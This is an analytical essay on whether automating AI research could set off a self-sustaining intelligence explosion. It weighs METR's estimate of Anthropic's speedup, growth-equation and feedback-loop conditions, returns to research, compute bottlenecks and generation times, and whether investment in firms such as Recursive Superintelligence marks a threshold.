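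METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on a combined index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

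Faster progress could have causes other than AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2. METR had no control group, so its estimate is a judgement based on interviews and internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

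The benchmarks also mostly cover well-specified tasks, which AI is best at and which are easiest to train for. Progress on open-ended work could have accelerated less.

A speedup close to twofold has already proved hard to describe. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a confidential version of the company's report gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The uncertainty range ran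 from 1.1 to 2.9, so no one could say with confidence whether the speedup was above or below 2.

Whether the rate of progress has doubled can also depend on the baseline. METR's earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's current policy refers to the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024.

### Whether people still do the part that matters

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still see AI as a very good tool for the researchers who drive progress, because people still choose the goals and judge the results. OpenAI itself describes humans as "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the total in August, even though every category had grown since January. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its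 November report complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

That settles the matter for the strictest definitions of self-design. No company has shown that its AI can build a frontier successor without people.

AI's contribution may still be large. METR estimated the pace of progress while people still chose the goals, and even so the pace had probably risen a good deal. Anthropic goes further and argues that progress would show "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because each person would steer more and more work. That claim is too strong, because if setting directions takes 5 per cent of the work and only people can do it, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at twentyfold however good Claude becomes at the rest. A twentyfold speed-up would be an enormous change, but after that, progress would stop accelerating from this source.

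The sceptics' case therefore depends on people continuing to supply the judgement, and the newest evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These are a few people's recollections about a sample of ideas, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from making a decisive suggestion to producing a useful graph. But unlike counts of lines of code, they concern the part of the work that sceptics expect people to keep.

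OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). If agents start to take over that work, high-level planning should become more than a minimal fraction of their output. But OpenAI would also have to show that researchers act on the plans.

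## Calculating whether self-improvement sustains itself

Suppose OpenAI builds its automated researcher, and machines take over all the work of improving AI. Progress would probably speed up sharply, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But progress would keep speeding up only if the machines' ability to find improvements grew faster than the difficulty of finding them.

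Improvements get harder to find. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and worked out how to balance model size against the amount of data, and they can't make those discoveries again. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour.

### A laboratory with no people in it

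*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses an imaginary laboratory to show how self-improvement could fail to sustain itself. The laboratory's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles. Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle".

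Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The first takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third a little over one. Improvements are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If this continued forever, all the doublings would fit into eight months.

Both laboratories are fully automated from the start, so full automation cannot be what separates them.

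### The growth equation

The growth equation from Sandberg's review covers both laboratories. With r in place of φ, it reads:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is the level of AI, and k is the fixed supply of chips, human staff and other outside inputs. The exponent r combines the help that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

When A doubles, the rate of improvement becomes 2^r times as high, but the next doubling has twice as far to go. It therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest go as follows:

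| | r = 1.3 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.81 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings multiply the level of AI by about a thousand. AI keeps improving in all three cases, but only r = 1.3 gives self-sustaining acceleration. In the imaginary laboratory, r is about 0.42 in the fizzle and 1.42 in the explosion.

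Eth and Davidson, and Chan and colleagues, use r for a different ratio, the number of times that AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. This is often called the *returns to research*. It is easy to confuse with the exponent because both equal 1 at the boundary between fizzling and accelerating. They differ elsewhere. An exponent of 0.7 makes each doubling take 23 per cent longer than the last, while returns of 0.7 make it take 35 per cent longer. If AI does all the research, and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work, the exponent equals 2 minus 1 divided by the returns. Returns of 0.7 correspond to an exponent of 0.57, and returns of 3 to an exponent of 1.67.

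### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues break r down into feedback loops. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute is needed to reach a given level of ability. One measure of it is the training time needed to match GPT-2, which better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

One loop runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones. A discovery can make the next one easier by providing a tool, or harder by using up an easy idea. The other loop runs through the AI systems themselves, since more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find further algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by one per cent. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and self-sustaining acceleration requires the strengths to add up to more than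 1:

a + b × c > 1

Progress accelerates if a + bc is greater than 1, where a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on new discoveries, b is the effect of efficiency on capability, and c is the effect of capability on new discoveries. For example, if a is 0.4, b is 2 and c is 0.35, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips halves c, the total falls to 0.75 and progress fizzles out. These effects are elasticities, and when they are constant, the total is the exponent r.

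In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct loop alone is well below 1. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found it too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, so the outcome depends on how much AI adds. Revenue and investment create further loops, mainly by paying for more chips and data, but extra chips count as an outside input.

The total can also change. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The combined cost falls from $2 million to $1.1 million, but further work on the cheaper process cannot bring it below $1 million. Other improvements are limited too. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which the total rises above 1 for a while and then drops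 back.

### Fifteen per cent per point

To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **Returns to research: about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled every year, and they assume that research effort did too.
- **Capability gained from efficiency: about 6.5.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency would do the same.
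- **Research effort gained from capability: unknown.** This is the extra research effort that results from each additional ECI point.

For the product to exceed 1, the third factor must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

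Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In the 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put the gain from Claude at about fourfold, so the estimated actual gain is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points and raises research effort by 47 per cent, but the next doubling requires a rise of about 100 per cent.

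The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. The fourfold figure also measures people's output, and people are only one of the inputs to research. In addition, the calculation combines one model's score with a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

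A more serious problem is that 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points, then to 4 times its original level over the last six. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the recent gain would be about 18 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

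The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from models released up to 2023, and another estimate they cite puts recent progress at tenfold a year. If only that figure changed, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent estimate would exceed it. However, research effort has probably also grown faster than they assume, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

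A statement by Kaplan in December gives some support to the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. He wrote that such progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that compute does not explain, so if they overestimate the compute, they underestimate the progress. But Kaplan's statement does not show how much of this progress came from AI and how much from a growing staff with more chips for experiments, and the third factor depends on that split.

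METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast does not show whether self-improvement sustains itself either. Anthropic's inputs were growing during that period, and AI could double the pace of progress once without accelerating it further. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Anthropic began to do this in September by releasing figures on how it allocates its compute.

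The calibration is best read as weak evidence that the loops have not been strong enough, on average, to sustain self-improvement since February 2025. Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, and Clark, also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

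### How quickly improvements get harder to find

Other researchers have estimated the returns to research from historical data, dividing a field's growth in efficiency by its growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collected the first six estimates below, five of them from the research group Epoch AI. The other two appear in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli.

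| Field | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Running AI models efficiently | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for returns in AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. They adjust the historical figures upwards because techniques applied after training add to the gains from better training, and because measures of efficiency miss some improvements in capability. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If returns stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

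These figures probably overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Most of them measure research effort by counting people, but compute was also growing rapidly. If the extra compute made many of the discoveries possible, some of the progress attributed to researchers was due to the chips. Eth and Davidson concede that holding hardware constant might significantly reduce the returns.

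The figures also describe human researchers, and AI researchers may run out of ideas sooner. METR compared the two at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. The comparison covered only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run, but it is a direct example of diminishing returns to AI labour.

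Tadepalli objects to treating all research labour as interchangeable. If it were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability. Efficiency gains alone stall on the tasks left to people, and capability gains alone stall because the same chips have to be spread across more tasks.

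Self-improvement sustains itself only if both the efficiency and the capability of AI improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, while research staff grew by a factor of 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors, which compares their rates of doubling, is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses the growth in the length of task that AI can complete, counting only the part due to better software. Combined with data on how long tasks take people, this gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

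Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges for his inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. Estimates of how fast efficiency is growing differ by a factor of ten or more, and knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

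In this model, some tasks always require people, but an intelligence explosion can still occur if the share of those tasks shrinks quickly enough.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments use, which may be the most important bottleneck. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold but the supply of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments of a given size. The extra researchers still help if careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits research however many researchers there are.

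*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by shifting heavily towards compute, the two are good substitutes. In the paper's first model the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in its relative price.

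The second model counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that experiments must grow in size along with the largest models. A company that doubles both its research chips and the compute for its main training run can therefore run no more experiments than before. The estimated elasticity in this model was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

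If the result with an elasticity above 1 is right, self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips is possible when the returns to research are high enough. If the result below 1 is right, it requires the direct loop from old discoveries to new ones to be stronger than 1 without any help from AI. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

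The data are too weak to choose between the models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used one-third as much compute as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong, particularly the second. However, taking the size of training runs into account changed the answer, which counts against the first model because the answer should have stayed the same if that model were correct.

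Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and better researchers would catch mistakes before starting a run and stop it once the result was clear. They might also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Eth and Davidson admit that small experiments may become less informative as models improve. For example, researchers might learn very little about a hypothetical GPT-12 from an experiment on a model the size of GPT-3.

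The dispute therefore depends on whether AI keeps getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to do this makes no difference, however good it is, because the compute needed for experiments still grows in step with the largest models. If the ability improved with every generation, it could make up for the shortage of compute.

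Kaplan's statement gives some support to both sides of this argument. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If frontier models can improve without ever-larger training runs, experiments don't have to keep growing either. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that labour can't easily replace it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

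### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the growth equation, any r above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity, where A becomes infinite in a finite time. If r is 1.3 and the first doubling takes one year, this happens after 5.3 years. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the singularity is partly a product of the equation's form. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A) instead, A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. Something like this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew.

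The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers have to finish a better model before they can use it. The time this takes is the *generation time*. Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. A then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each generation takes six months, this growth takes two and a half years, and A remains finite after any number of generations. Under the continuous version of the same rule, with r equal to 2, A reaches infinity in six months.

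A mathematical singularity would require generation times to shrink towards zero, as they do in Chalmers's speed explosion. Ord thinks this very unlikely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but gains from that alone would soon run out. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how well that would work.

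Ord describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion. At first, human researchers drive steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. Self-sustaining acceleration happens only during the second stage, so it could end while AI was still improving very quickly.

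This also limits what measurements can prove. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Growth would be accelerating, but even if the pattern continued for ever, the measure would not reach infinity in finite time. Ord concludes that an exponent above 1 over a limited period is evidence that an explosion is under way, but cannot confirm it. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that does reach infinity in finite time. On that definition, no finite set of measurements could establish that one had begun.

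### What to add to a self-design threshold

A self-design threshold is based on who does the research. To find out whether progress sustains its own acceleration, an observer also has to check whether each doubling takes less time than the last, after allowing for growth in chips and staff.

The speed of progress just after automation is a poor guide to whether self-improvement sustains itself. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes a month and the returns to research are 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about 30-fold in ten months. An observer might well conclude that an explosion had begun, even though each doubling took longer than the one before.

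Telling the two apart in time would be difficult. One estimate Tadepalli uses is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If r were 1.3 and one doubling of efficiency took 8.4 months, the next would take 6.8 months, well inside that interval. The sixth doubling would take only three months and be much easier to detect, but by the time it began, nearly two and a half years would have passed and efficiency would have risen 32-fold.

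Requiring machines to do all of the research could also set the threshold too late, since in Tadepalli's model progress can accelerate while people still do some of it. A self-design threshold is therefore better kept separate from a test for acceleration. Reaching it can matter for safety even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

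He suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers could record these times far more easily than anyone can estimate an elasticity. If generation times stopped falling and the gain from each generation stopped growing, the acceleration would be ending.

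## Deciding what investors would have to fund

A machine's design for a better AI system has no effect until someone pays for the chips and electricity to build it and waits for a training run that may fail. The investment threshold treats that payment as the start of an intelligence explosion. This threshold is appealing because people who risk money on a design reveal what they think of it, and outsiders can sometimes see the investment.

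Good, Chalmers and Anthropic all define the turning point by what machines can do, regardless of who pays. An investment threshold is a possible alternative to their definitions, and its value depends on what investors would have to fund. There are at least three versions:

- **Company version:** investors fund a company that aims to automate AI research.
- **Design version:** investors pay to build a particular AI system that a machine has designed.
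- **Preference version:** investors choose a machine's design over a human one because they expect a higher return.

Investors can meet the company version before any machine has designed anything. The design version requires a finished design, but investors may back it without having seen a human alternative. The preference version is the best measure of the quality of the machine's work, but it is also the hardest to observe because investors rarely publish the proposals they reject.

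The design version needs a rule about who made the design. Investors in an AI company usually buy shares and let its managers decide what to build. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August, so anyone funding Anthropic is already paying for some design work done by AI. The design version stays distinct only if investors fund a named system whose design would have been as good without human help.

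Chips would fit this rule better than language models, because engineers finish a chip's design before a factory makes it, and the manufacturing order has a date and a price. But if a machine arranged the components and people decided what the chip should do, the machine would have done only part of the design.

### Companies that have raised the money

If the threshold is funding a company to build self-improving AI, investors have already met it. Recursive Superintelligence launched in May 2026 with $650 million, at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). Alphabet's venture fund, GV, and the investment firm Greycroft led the round. The chipmaker Nvidia and the venture arm of its rival AMD also took part. The company plans to build AI that improves AI and then extend the method to other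 sciences, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*.

Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded with three colleagues, has a similar plan. Axios reported that Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led its funding, and that Google provided backing and computing power. According to Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop*, the AI will propose experiments, run thousands of them in parallel and learn from the results. The founders will first use the system for their own machine-learning research. Radical Ventures' *Our Investment in Discovery Loop* lists engineering, medicine, materials science and clean energy as later targets.

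Clark mentions a third start-up, Mirendil, whose stated goal is "building systems that excel at AI R&D". He writes that, with the large developers included, hundreds of billions of dollars are going into organisations that want to automate AI research. Not all of that money goes towards automating AI research, because companies such as OpenAI also spend heavily on serving their existing customers.

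The backers' explanations suggest that they are betting largely on people. In *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* (Jacobs and Dean), Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures calls the company's founders "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever". They had presented their slides to the firm only a few weeks earlier. GV makes a more technical argument in *Recursive Superintelligence*, that the industry needs new "S-curves" to complement the gains from pretraining. An S-curve rises quickly and then levels off, so an investor could accept that argument without expecting an explosion.

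Some backers could profit even if self-improvement fails. Nvidia and AMD sell chips that AI companies need, so a new laboratory is a potential customer as well as an investment.

One later deal comes closer to the design version. In July, Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its automated research system on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). If the system chooses its own experiments, some of this money will pay to build things a machine thought of. But most experiments don't produce a successor system, and Amazon is selling a service rather than investing in a design.

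### "Fund UberTool?"

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked in a blog post, "Fund UberTool?", when a company of this kind would deserve an investor's money. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post and the argument that followed.

Hanson begins with tools that help improve other tools. If A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, the three tools form a cycle. When a cycle is short and its links are strong, the whole set can improve quickly in what he calls a storm of mutual improvement. These storms usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

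He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it wants to spend millions of dollars pushing them through such a storm. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its toolmakers more productive. It plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries.

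Hanson accepts that even a tiny chance of such a gain might justify the investment, but he asks what would convince an investor that UberTool had even that chance.

Yudkowsky replied that the company would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry. He thought farming was too low a standard, and that requiring an innovation that looked much larger than farming, without exaggeration, would leave a margin of safety. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in the plan wouldn't act that way. If he is right, the financial case an ordinary investor asks for could be a reason to doubt the company.

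Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had a detailed and largely correct picture of the future, a skilled team and years to work on it. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

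Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small team of AI minds should succeed where such a company would not.

Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he saw no reason why AI should build on its own gains better than a human team with good tools.

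Yudkowsky's position is stronger now than it was in 2008, because a laboratory that can run vast numbers of AI researchers could produce many of the small insights itself, which Engelbart's team could not. It would still need users, because they run into problems that the builders never thought to test for.

An investor in UberTool should therefore ask for records of several rounds of improvement, showing that each version of the tools shortened the work on the next. A single demonstration would not be enough, since Engelbart gave one of the best ever and his tools did not set off runaway improvement.

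The investor also needs to know whether the company can keep its gains. Hanson argued that information leaks narrow the gap between competitors, and that this was the main reason the gains from farming and industry were less lopsided than those from some earlier innovations. If the methods of self-improving AI leaked in the same way, they could transform the economy while earning their original backers an ordinary return. Investors might then refuse to fund a design that would have started an explosion.

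### Good's estimates of cost and value

In his 1965 paper, Good tried to estimate the value of a similar bet. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he warned that "the sign is uncertain": the value could be negative, since the machine might make the human race redundant.

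He reckoned $100 billion might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and thought even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine".

Good had already described how the spending might pay off in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more again. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and considered it "cheap at the price".

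On the 1965 figures, spending a millikeynes to try to gain a megakeynes breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. An investor who accepted those figures could sensibly fund the machine while being almost certain that it would fail. A decision to invest is therefore very weak evidence of how likely the investor thinks success is, unless the size of the expected payoff is also known.

Recursive's valuation has the same ambiguity. Suppose the company will be worth $1 trillion if self-improvement succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ignoring interest and later share issues, a valuation of $4.65 billion implies about a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If the company would be worth only $50 billion on success, the same valuation implies about 9 per cent. The true chance could be lower than either figure, because even if self-improvement fails, the company might be worth something to a buyer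 who wanted only its staff.

Another problem with using Good's figures as a guide to investors is that the builders of an ultraintelligent machine would collect only part of its value to the world, just as Keynes did not collect £100,000 million for his ideas. This gap matters most for benefits that nobody can easily charge for, such as a better chance of human survival.

Good was also too pessimistic about how early in development the money would come. He expected large grants to follow what people and machines would achieve together by about 1980. Recursive raised its $650 million when it was four months old, with fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026).

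### Choosing between two designs

The preference version needs an actual comparison. Suppose an investor can back either a human team's design for a new AI model or a machine's. Either model will bring in $400 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The figures are invented.

| | Human team's design | Machine's design |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the design | $20 million | $2 million |
| Cost of building it | $100 million | $100 million |
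| Chance of success | 60% | 50% |
| Expected payoff | $240 million | $200 million |
| Expected gain after costs | $120 million | $98 million |

The investor should choose the human team, even though the machine's design work costs only a tenth as much. Most of the money goes on building the model, so the saving on design cannot make up for a much lower chance of success. The machine's design would be the better investment if its success rate were above 55.5 per cent. It would also be better at 50 per cent if the model cost only $70 million to build, because the expected gain would then be $128 million.

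At a success rate of 56 per cent, the investor would prefer the machine's design even though the human team's was still more likely to work. Meeting the preference version therefore wouldn't prove that machines had become better designers than people, because their work might only be good enough for the price.

The decision also depends on how the investor arrived at 50 per cent. Suppose five of the machine's ten previous designs worked. Two more successes would raise its record to seven out of twelve, or 58 per cent, and reverse the decision. With so few results, the true rate could easily be far above or below 50 per cent, so a short run of luck could raise the estimate above the investment threshold.

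Even an investor's well-founded preference might have little to do with self-improvement, because investors expect a return from customers, who may want a cheaper chatbot more than a better AI researcher.

### Bad bets, early money and private budgets

Investors can be wrong in either direction. Anyone who had funded Good's machine in time for 1978 would have been decades too early. Engelbart's backers withdrew, although many of his ideas later became part of everyday computing. A costly mistake is still better evidence of belief than a free prediction, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct. Under a stricter rule, the explosion would begin only once investors had seen how the first machine-made design performed and then paid for another. This would exclude some bad investments but put the start later.

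The money can also arrive long before there is anything to build. This is a serious problem for the company version, since a start-up may spend years looking for a method that works, or never find one. The delay is shorter in the design version because the design already exists. It would be shorter still if the count began when the developer starts spending money on the build, instead of when investors sign the agreement.

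A more fundamental difficulty is that a rich company doesn't need outside investors. Google can pay for a training run from its own budget, and a government can pay from taxes. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so venture capitalists would have little to fund.

Counting anyone who controls scarce resources as an investor would close this loophole. A research director who gives 10,000 chips to a machine's proposal and turns down a colleague's has made much the same choice as the investor in the example. But the criterion would lose much of its appeal, because outsiders rarely see such decisions. Companies would have to disclose how much of their research compute went to projects that machines had proposed, and which human proposals they had rejected.

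The rule needs a further change to cover governments. A defence ministry might choose a machine's design because it expected a military advantage rather than profit. The preference version would then have to refer to whatever the funder values. The ministry would also probably keep its choice and its reasons secret.

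## Checking whether AI's earnings pay for its further growth

Investors who fund a machine-designed system usually expect to earn their money back from customers. If they do, the developer can spend the revenue on more compute and data to build better models, which bring in more revenue. This economic loop could speed up AI progress even where the research loop is too weak to do so alone.

### Adding revenue to the research loop

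Cunningham and colleagues extend their research-only condition, a + bc > 1, to include money. As before, a measures how existing algorithms affect new discoveries, b how efficiency affects capability, and c how capability affects discoveries. When a is below 1, the old condition is equivalent to bc/(1 − a) > 1. The extended condition adds two terms:

bc/(1 − a) + mt + bms/(1 − a) > 1

The new letters, m, t and s, are also elasticities. They measure how strongly better AI raises economic output (m), how strongly training compute and data raise capability (t), and how strongly the compute that researchers use for experiments and for running AI systems contributes to new discoveries (s). If better AI brings in no money, m is zero and only the research loop remains.

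Suppose a, b and m are all 0.5, c and t are 0.6, and s is 0.4. These values are invented.

| Loop | How it works | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Better AI finds better algorithms | 0.6 |
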